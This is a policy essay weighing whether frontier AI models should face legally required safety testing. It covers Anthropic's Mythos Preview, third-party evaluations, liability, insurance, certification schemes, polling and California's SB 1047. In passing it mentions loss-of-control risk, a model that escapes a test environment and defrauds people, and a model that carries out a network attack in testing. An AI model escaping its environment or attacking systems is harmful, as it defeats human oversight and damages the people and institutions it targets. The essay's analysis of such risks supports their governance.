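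That reply has two weaknesses. A public tracker of released models can warn customers, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. Companies can also weaken voluntary commitments. The *AI Safety Index* reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Some of the recent progress is not purely voluntary either, because several companies expanded their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

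The evidence supports the premise because the premise is only about "some developers", and one badly tested model could be enough to cause harm. It gives less reason to think that the companies with the best records would stop testing. It also does not show that a legal duty would make the lagging companies test better. Mistral, which came last in the ratings, is based in the European Union, which already required testing but could not yet fine companies that failed to do it.

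### Required tests would change what developers or governments do

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a test result changing a release. Early signs of the model's ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide use inside the company. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Testing then revealed the model's hacking skills, and on 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting the release.

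In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar strength, for general use. Before the release, Anthropic's staff and outsiders attacked its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The tests led to a delay of about two months, which gave software maintainers time to fix flaws and the company time to build better protection.

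But no law required any of this. According to a footnote in the system card, even Anthropic's own safety policy did not require withholding Mythos Preview. The episode shows that test results matter to a developer willing to act on them, but it gives no evidence about unwilling developers, for whom a testing duty would matter most.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is less encouraging. It collects 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and classes 179 of them as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), it could find no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Governments did little better. Of 211 adverse findings that the paper could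 trace, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one led to binding action.

These figures probably overstate the neglect, because a company that fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the tester would count as not having responded. They also cover a period when hardly any government could compel a company to respond. The authors therefore propose formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Anyone who accepts this proposal must also accept that a duty to test is not enough without some duty to act on the results.

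Some people who are very worried about AI think that testing could make matters worse. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* points to experts who warn of human extinction but disagree about almost everything else, and argues that such deep uncertainty calls for caution. It says evaluations shift the burden of proof away from companies, because if outsiders have to find evidence of danger, a model will look safe enough to release when they find none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* raises a more practical worry, that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect companies more than people, even though such assessment "might seem like common sense".

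The objection depends on how a law treats an inconclusive test result. A rule that let a developer proceed unless testers proved danger would have the effect the essay describes. But Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 left the burden of proof with the company, which had to rule out danger to avoid stricter safeguards.

Governments have responded to test results too, though not always in public. The findings about Mythos Preview led to new calls in Washington for official review of frontier models, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order requiring models to be "proven safe" before release. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that by September the government had a framework for evaluating which frontier models could be released, and that almost nobody outside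 the government knew its contents.

This is the weakest of the first four premises. Tests have changed important decisions, but mostly where a developer already wanted to act or a government had informal influence. A legal duty to test would be more likely to change behaviour if it also required the developer to publish the result, explain its response or reduce the risk.

### Why Dario Amodei changed his mind

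Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected mandatory tests as premature before he came to support them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalled that in 2023 and 2024 he already thought future models might help people make biological weapons or might escape human control. But he did not know what form the risks would take, how best to test for them, or what would reduce them. A law written then could have forced companies to do a lot of low-value work while missing the most important dangers.

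He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, he wrote, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list at all. The 95% figure seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. When this happens, a company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a statute.

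Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Amodei hoped that developers' reports would show which dangers were real, so that legislators could later write narrower and better rules. After Mythos Preview, he decided it was time for such rules. He now wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others) and the government to have the power to block a model that fails.

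Amodei's own reasoning supports this change more strongly for hacking, where Mythos Preview provided hard evidence, than for biology and loss of control. On those two, he wrote only that serious risks "may soon follow" or "may not be far behind", which is roughly what he believed in 2024. A critic could therefore use his earlier argument against those parts of his current list. Amodei could answer that waiting for proof is riskier with biological weapons, where he thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the size of the possible harm and does not show that testers now know what to test for.

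Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A large developer might find mandatory tests easier to afford than its rivals would. These suspicions are a good reason to want evidence from outside Anthropic, and the British institute and Epoch AI have supplied some on hacking.

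### The comparison with aircraft, drugs and cars

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to modern life but can kill many people if a company designs them badly. He takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model for an AI regulator. American law treats these three products quite differently, although comparing AI to them makes required testing sound ordinary.

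A drug company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, and then on people, usually in three phases of trials. It sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it.

An aircraft manufacturer also needs approval from the FAA, which must certify each new type of aircraft. The manufacturer carries out most of the ground and flight tests. FAA staff check the work, but the agency also authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to check it on the agency's behalf. Critics partly blamed this arrangement for the failure to catch the design faults of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The value of approval for AI models would likewise depend on the quality of the checking.

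American carmakers certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards, many of which describe a test and a passing result, such as a limit on the force that a crash-test dummy may experience. The manufacturer certifies that its cars comply and can then sell them without prior approval. The agency buys some cars on the open market, tests them and can order a recall. A manufacturer does not have to run the test exactly as the standard describes it, as long as it takes reasonable care and has good grounds for certifying. In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car.

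Two rich jurisdictions demand proof that cars are safe, but only one makes the manufacturer wait for permission, so a law can require testing without requiring prior approval. Amodei's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release, so on this point it may be closer to American car law than to the aviation system he names.

Self-certification works for cars partly because the standards are public and anyone with the right equipment can repeat the test. Frontier AI does not yet have agreed tests with agreed passing scores. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot recall the model the way a carmaker can recall a faulty car. An AI law that copied the American car system would need to address both problems.

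Belfield cites rules from other industries. The operator of a nuclear plant must present a structured argument that the plant is safe before building or running it, and a rocket company needs permission before each launch. Belfield suggests that regulators could at first ask for a similar argument before a large training run, and might later require permission for the run itself. Such rules would cover harm from a model that is still in-house, but would also give the government far more control than any of the rules for cars.

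Castro thinks the comparison with drugs is mistaken because drugs are physical substances that act on people's bodies, while AI models are information products, closer to software, publishing or speech. The United States has long refused to make people get government approval before they publish, and punishes fraud, defamation and incitement afterwards. He adds that even the narrow rule requiring former national security officials to submit their books for review has caused years of disputes.

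Castro is right that much of what people get from a model is text. But when the British testers connected Mythos Preview to a network, it carried out an attack. Software that can do that has physical and financial effects, even if it is called an information product. Castro's free-speech argument also targets prior approval, so it has less force against a duty to test. A developer that had to run tests and keep the results could still publish any model, though a duty to publish the results might raise its own free-speech questions.

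Castro's other main objection is delay. The FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, by his figures, while AI developers often release new models within months. Amodei has a similar complaint about medicine. He says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs will overwhelm it. An AI agency with the FAA's procedures and too few staff could easily cause the delays that Castro expects.

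Testing an AI model takes much less time than that, however. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after first using it internally, and in that time the company ran its own tests and let government bodies and other outsiders run theirs. Testers might reasonably want longer, but not nine years. Under a rule like the one for American cars, a developer that had finished its tests would not have to wait for an official's approval.

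Castro supports government testing. He wants Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models and develop safeguards in partnership with the companies. His main disagreement with someone who would require testing but not approval is over whether developers can be relied on to keep cooperating when a test is slow, expensive or likely to embarrass them.

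## AI laws that do not require testing

Many AI laws deal with harms that people can find without testing, so the claim that any sensible AI law must require safety testing is false if taken literally.

### Laws against particular uses

A European ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). If a company advertises an app for undressing people in photographs, a regulator can use the advertisement to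 establish the offence.

The ban also covers general image generators. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned images without significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against this. The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent" the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider could hardly demonstrate this without testing its system, although the ban does not explicitly require tests. The drafters seem to have expected testing, because they wrote that the ban on child abuse material should leave room for legitimate red teaming to check compliance.

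The duty to label AI output is a clearer counterexample. The AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can read. A company might test whether its marks survive editing, but it does not need to test its model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack a hospital.

Supporters of required testing can reasonably answer that their claim covers only laws on severe risks from the most capable models. Laws against particular uses handle these risks less well. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law punished only the fraudsters, the police would have to pursue each case, and the developer would have little or no duty to prevent the next day's frauds. Ball, who later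 complained of a hidden licensing regime, still thinks that developers must bear some of this burden.

Even the narrower claim is too broad if it applies to each law separately. A statute that only protected whistleblowers at AI companies would deal with severe risks, and it would be odd to reject it for lacking a testing clause. It is more useful to ask whether a country's laws as a whole could handle severe risks well without any duty to test. People have proposed five ways to do this.

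### Disclosure alone

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, focused on transparency, and SB 53 became law three months later. The idea is that making developers publish what they do about safety lets customers, investors and journalists put pressure on the careless ones.

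Disclosure rules make sense when nobody knows which tests matter, which is why Amodei once preferred them. But disclosure depends on testing, because a developer that has not looked for a danger has nothing to report about it. A law that required only disclosure could even reward developers for not testing. A company that tests its model and finds that it can attack hospitals must publish that result, while a rival that never ran the test can truthfully publish a less alarming report. SB 53 reduces this problem by holding large developers to their own published frameworks.

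Readers must also be able to check what they are told. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The California group, whose motto was "trust but verify", wanted both disclosure and outside assessment of the models, with legal protection for researchers who assess them in good faith.

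### Liability after harm

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is the best-known advocate of using liability to address catastrophic AI risks. Under tort law, which lets people sue for wrongful injury or loss, a developer whose model causes harm may have to pay for it. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers before they cause harm. The legislature does not have to guess which tests are worthwhile, because the developer, which knows most about its own model, decides how much to spend and on what. This would avoid the problem Amodei worried about in 2023, a statute full of tests for the wrong dangers.

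American tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care, without specifically requiring testing. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) described SB 1047 as largely an attempt to spell out what reasonable care means for frontier models. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, including how they would test, for models that cost over $100 million to train. After a late amendment that Anthropic had requested, the attorney general could have sued only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. So the most prominent American bill to rely on liability also contained a testing requirement. Without such a requirement, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have few precedents to go on.

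A simple example shows when liability is enough. Suppose a developer could pay $10 billion in damages before going bankrupt. Its new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and testing the model and fixing the problems found would cut that chance to 1%. Suppose also that the developer is strictly liable, meaning it must pay for the harm however careful it was.

If the disaster would cost $10 billion, roughly as much as NotPetya did, the developer's expected damages are $200 million without testing (2% of $10 billion) and $100 million with it. Testing saves the developer $100 million on average, so if testing costs $60 million, a sensible developer will test without being told to.

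Now suppose the disaster would cost $500 billion, and that finding the danger takes a longer testing programme costing $300 million. Cutting the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% prevents $5 billion of harm on average, so the programme is well worth its cost to the public. But the developer still can't pay more than $10 billion, so testing saves it only $100 million on average, and it will skip the programme.

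Economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Liability still gives it some reason to test, but that reason stops growing once the harm exceeds what the company can pay, so liability works worst on a developer with a powerful model and little money. A developer that could pay $100 billion would save $1 billion by testing, so it would spend the $300 million.

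The usual American rule is negligence, under which a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing. If courts accept the testing programme as reasonable care, this strengthens the incentive to test, because testing saves the developer the whole $200 million of expected damages instead of half. But that saving is still less than the $300 million cost of testing. Negligence can also discourage testing, because courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and a worrying test result is good evidence that it was. A developer that doubts it can fix a problem may prefer not to find it, unless courts make clear that failing to look is itself careless.

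These calculations all assume that victims can prove which model was involved. If they had only a 50% chance of proving it, testing against the $10 billion disaster would save the developer $50 million under strict liability, so even the $60 million programme would cost more than it saved.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (Weil, 2024) proposes letting courts add punitive damages when an accident could easily have become a catastrophe, even if the developer was not malicious or reckless. Courts cannot collect $500 billion after a catastrophe, but they can collect a large sum after a smaller accident.

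Suppose the model also has a 20% chance of causing a $50 million accident of this kind, and testing would cut that to 10%. With ordinary damages, testing saves the developer another $5 million in expected costs. If the court would add $5 billion in punitive damages, that saving rises to $505 million, which makes the $300 million programme worth paying for.

This works only if smaller accidents tend to come first and courts recognise them as near misses. A model that caused no accidents before it helped someone make a biological weapon would never trigger the punitive award. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and the award in the example is a hundred times those damages. With a multiple of nine, the award would be $450 million, and testing would save only about $50 million on top of the original $100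 million.

Ball objects for a different reason. He thinks developers should not usually be liable for what their customers do. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and nobody holds an electricity supplier responsible for every crime committed with a computer. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so Ball doubts that courts could say which misuses a developer should have foreseen. He accepts liability when the developer itself is at fault, for example if its model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people.

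The phone company comparison is weaker for the dangers that prompt calls for testing. A phone company does not give fraudsters skills they lack, but frontier models might give attackers abilities they would not otherwise have. Ball's practical complaints apply either way. Juries with no expertise would write the first standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. Most lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement, so courts would produce few precedents. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He thinks anyone harmed by it would find Anthropic the easiest target, however little Anthropic had to do with the harm.

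### Insurance

One answer to the judgment-proof problem is to require developers to carry insurance. The main advocate of this has been Cristian Trout of the AI Underwriting Company, who takes nuclear power as the precedent. American nuclear operators must carry insurance against accidents, and the law caps their liability. In 2024 Trout proposed that frontier developers likewise be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and be required to insure against them.

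Suppose the law made the developer in the example buy $50 billion of insurance. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be 2% of that, or $1 billion, for the untested model and 1%, or $500 million, for the tested one. Testing would save $500 million in premiums alone, so the developer would run the $300 million programme even though the law didn't require it.

But the incentive exists only if the insurer can tell the two models apart. Otherwise it will charge both developers the same. Fire insurers have records of many fires, while an insurer of catastrophic AI risks has no past catastrophes to count and would have to rely heavily on tests and inspections. Brundage and colleagues rate the best current outside assessments of AI companies at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where assessors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Insurers using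 such assessments would offer lower premiums to companies that present themselves well, along with those that are safe.

Insurers may also refuse to sell coverage. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made insurance hard to afford or impossible to get for American makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment, as well as for day-care providers and town governments. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer offered it, the rule would keep models off the market and make insurers the gatekeepers that critics of testing fear. Some insurers have already asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

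Trout suggested that the state insure losses that no private insurer will cover and charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. That could work without a statutory list of tests, though the experts would need evidence for their estimates.

### Certified private governance

Under Ball's own proposal, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members every year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued in tort over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball would allow several bodies to compete, so that they could try different methods and developers could leave a body that became slow or expensive.

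Competition of this kind could easily reward the most lenient body. To prevent that, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. A careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because it could lose its immunity if another developer certified by the same body caused a disaster.

A statute like this would impose no duty to test, but it would still rely on testing throughout. Ball expects the private bodies to design model evaluations, and he lists giving models to the government for national security tests before release among the safeguards that a governance system should encourage. The statute would differ from a law that requires testing in who decides on the tests and why developers agree to them.

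The proposal's weakness is that immunity from lawsuits is worth only as much as the lawsuits would have cost the developer. In the example, that is at most $200 million, assuming the disaster comes from misuse. If a private body insisted on the $300 million programme, the developer would do better to stay out and risk being sued. Immunity alone therefore can't motivate a developer to spend more on safety than liability would. Ball also offers a second reward, a quasi-official certificate that might help developers win customers in regulated industries, and he thinks this could matter far more to them than a fine. If the certificate brought in another $150 million, the developer would gain by joining.

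The table compares these rules for the $500 billion disaster, where the testing programme costs $300 million.

| Rule | What the developer gains by testing | Would it pay for the programme? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | No |
| Negligence | $200 million | No |
| Strict liability with a $5 billion punitive award after a near miss | More than $500 million | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance of $50 billion | More than $500 million | Yes, if the insurer can judge the tests |
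| Certification in return for immunity | $200 million, plus any new business | Only if the certificate brings in over $100 million |

The figures are invented, and different figures would change some of the answers. The more reliable pattern is that rules threatening only the developer's own money are less effective against the largest harms, which supporters of a testing duty care about most.

Nobody has tried Ball's scheme, and California's legislature dropped the similar certificates in early drafts of SB 813.

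### Strengthening society's defences

The remaining alternative places no requirements on developers and instead prepares the rest of society for harm from AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, testing one company's model, or even stopping its release, protects people only until someone else releases a similar one. They favour a broad mix of defences, and argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected of them and "must become central". Two of the three had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and rejected the view of it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

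A resilience law might require hospitals to install security updates within days, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. NotPetya spread partly by exploiting a flaw in computers whose owners had not installed Microsoft's fix. Prompt updates would have limited the damage, and they would help just as much against an attacker using a frontier model, including a foreign or stolen one that no domestic testing law could cover.

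Defences must also cover the AI that institutions themselves adopt. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. Much of that safeguarding falls to the operators of power grids and water systems, and a developer's tests before release could not replace it.

Resilience comes closest to replacing a duty to test, because many defences are worth having whatever the next model can do. It still benefits from tests, because defenders with limited money need to learn which attacks are becoming easier, and to learn it early, as software maintainers did with Mythos Preview. Kapoor and colleagues also test models, without any legal duty on developers. They have begun to examine whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, and so far expert reviewers have firmly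 rejected the agents' papers. But outsiders who wait for a public release can't give defenders a head start.

Some defences are also slow. A hospital can install a software update in an afternoon, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months at best. A country that relied on resilience alone against such dangers would accept serious losses while it built its defences.

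### The claim that survives

None of the five alternatives makes testing unnecessary for the most severe risks. Disclosure laws depend on developers having test results to disclose, and insurers and certifiers need those results to judge a developer. Liability works largely by giving developers a reason to test. Resilience can reduce risk a good deal without tests, but it helps less against dangers that spread faster than defences improve. Ball, Weil, Trout and Bommasani all co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' proposal for rigorous outside assessment of frontier developers. They may not endorse all of it, but their co-authorship suggests that people who favour quite different legal tools see a use for outside checks.

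The fifth premise of the argument, that no other legal tool can do the same job, is too strong. Compulsory insurance might lead to the same tests as a statutory duty to test, if insurers were willing to sell it and able to judge the risk. Ordinary liability may be enough where a developer can pay for the harm it might cause and victims can trace the harm to its model.

If a frontier model could plausibly cause harm far beyond what its developer could pay for, and faster than society could defend itself, some rule among a country's laws should ensure that competent people test the model before it can do that harm. Not every AI law has to contain such a rule. A direct duty to test is the simplest option, and the only one considered here that does not depend on a developer's wealth or an insurer's willingness to sell coverage.

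## How much agreement there is about testing

Supporters of a duty to test often add that it should be easy to enact because hardly anybody objects to testing. They can cite promises by AI companies, opinion polls, and even critics of licensing who want the government to test more models. But most of these companies and critics have agreed only to testing that a developer can refuse, while the public supports making it mandatory.

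### What developers have agreed to

In July 2023 several leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a voluntary commitment to the Biden White House to test new systems before release, using outside experts as well as their own staff. The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 went further, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below them. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise. One signatory, Zhipu AI (since renamed Z.ai), still had no published safety framework when the Future of Life Institute compared developers in 2026.

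Government testing also depends on agreements with AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI reached theirs in August 2024 with the body now called CAISI, which has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, describes the arrangements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, which is better access than many private evaluators get. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Any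 improvements developers make in response are voluntary.

Compulsory sharing has been more controversial, even when it covered only test results. President Biden had ordered frontier developers to give the federal government their safety test results. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 and counted the requirement among his predecessor's "radical practices". Sixteen months later, Trump's administration was signing agreements to test unreleased models.

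### Critics of licensing who accept testing

Turner Loesel is a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. He opposes any rule requiring government approval before a model is released, because he expects officials to use it to extract political concessions. But he doesn't object to CAISI. He repeats a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, so the government has time to identify threats and coordinate a response. Daniel Castro, who also opposes approval requirements, wants Congress to give CAISI more money.

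These are real concessions to the supporters of testing, but they are conditional. Loesel likes the arrangement partly because it needs "no new legislation and no novel legal authority", so a statute that made the same tests compulsory would remove one of his reasons for supporting them. Citing him as proof that *required* testing is uncontroversial leaves out the main point of his article.

### What the polls asked

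Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Someone could agree with either statement while thinking of a ban on deepfakes or age limits for chatbots, so neither figure is much evidence of support for testing.

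A survey by the polling company Verasight is more useful because Verasight asked about testing directly. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported requiring companies to publish their safety-test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The survey covered 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

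In the same survey, 80% would let federal officials block a system found to be risky. That is nine points lower than for the other two rules but still a large majority. Critics sometimes reply that people who want guardrails have not endorsed a blocking power, which is a fair objection to the 91% figure but not to this one. A better criticism is that respondents were asked only about systems already found to be risky. Someone could support blocking a model known to be dangerous and still object to blocking one because of an ambiguous test score.

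Support is lower when pollsters offer an alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety and security standards won against every alternative, according to the group's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They beat having no regulation by 78% to 8%, although that option was described as placing all responsibility on users, which few people would find attractive. They beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%.

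In the most relevant pair, voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The AI Policy Institute reports that they also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. These majorities are large, but well short of nine in ten. The two pollsters worded their questions differently and polled different groups, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, people often agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when nobody mentions an alternative.

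In 2025 Gallup asked US adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Eighty percent said it should, 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. Public Citizen (2026), summarizing the same survey, reports that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products for safety.

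So the public, including people in both parties, seems to want required testing. It is harder to judge from polls whether legislators and companies will accept a particular law. California tried to pass a testing law in 2024.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these, if the fine-tuning was extensive and cost more than $10 million.

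Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

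The company would have had to meet these duties before using the model in-house for almost anything except training and evaluation. The bill would therefore have covered much of the internal use that a rule about releases misses.

The bill also prohibited a developer from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction to stop a release.

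Under this law, the imaginary company whose model attacked simulated hospitals would have had to judge whether its new safeguards made the risk reasonable. If it thought they did, it could have released the model on 1 April without asking anyone for permission. It would then have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance by 1 May.

An earlier version of the bill came closer to licensing. In a June 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". It called basic risk assessments, and a ban on using models in extreme cases, "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. But the committee's own amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before they could use or release a covered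 model. Developers would have needed a private auditor's approval, so opponents who saw a gatekeeper in the June version were right. By August the bill no longer required the certificate, only the yearly audit.

### Wiener's argument

Senator Scott Wiener's main defence of his AI bill was that it required nothing new. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, quoted him as saying that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, he said that the bill simply required the testing that developers had repeatedly promised.

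He was largely right about testing but less right about the rest of the bill, because the companies had not promised to hire auditors to check their compliance with a state law, or to pay a percentage of their training costs if they broke it. In Seoul they had promised to hold back models that crossed thresholds the companies set themselves, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide what risk was unreasonable.

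### Who objected, and to what

The Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. By August, when the Assembly approved the final version by 48 to 15, the opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, CalMatters reported. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported it. The Senate then passed the final version by 29 votes to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though Wiener had softened the bill over the summer.

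Much of the dispute was over liability. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, complained that developers would face harsh penalties for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse of their models. Anthropic objected that the attorney general could sue a developer for negligence when no disaster had happened. Wiener narrowed that power, replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one, and dropped a proposed state regulatory body.

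Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. These amendments had kept the duty to test, so that duty cannot have been Anthropic's main objection.

Other opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that it addressed hypothetical risks of the technology instead of concrete risks from particular applications. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint. This complaint is partly an objection to required testing, since a general-purpose model has to be tested for what it might do in many applications. But Ng's main examples of waste were the lawyers, auditors and consultants start-ups might have to hire.

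The duties over modified models were harder to separate from testing, because a developer's testing procedure had to consider the risks from both the original model and modified copies. In the June version, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model using computing power equal to nearly a third of the original training threshold. The Assembly committee doubted that developers could guarantee safety across so much further training. Companies that publish their models' weights had the most to fear from this, because they cannot control what others do with the weights.

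OpenAI objected to regulation at the state level. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, nuclear and similar risks were matters of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It supported the bill's aim of safe development and release. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to enforcement by the state attorney general and to a new state board, though it did not object to having to test.

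In a coalition letter, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) took a similar position. It said that many of its members had supported the White House commitments and that they might support something similar in California the following year, perhaps as a bill, but that they would not support SB 1047.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the objection most directly about testing. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy". She thought it premature to base legal duties on safety evaluations because developers had no standardised ones for confirming that a model could cause critical harm. She also said that the bill required companies to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist, although the final text only required them to consider it.

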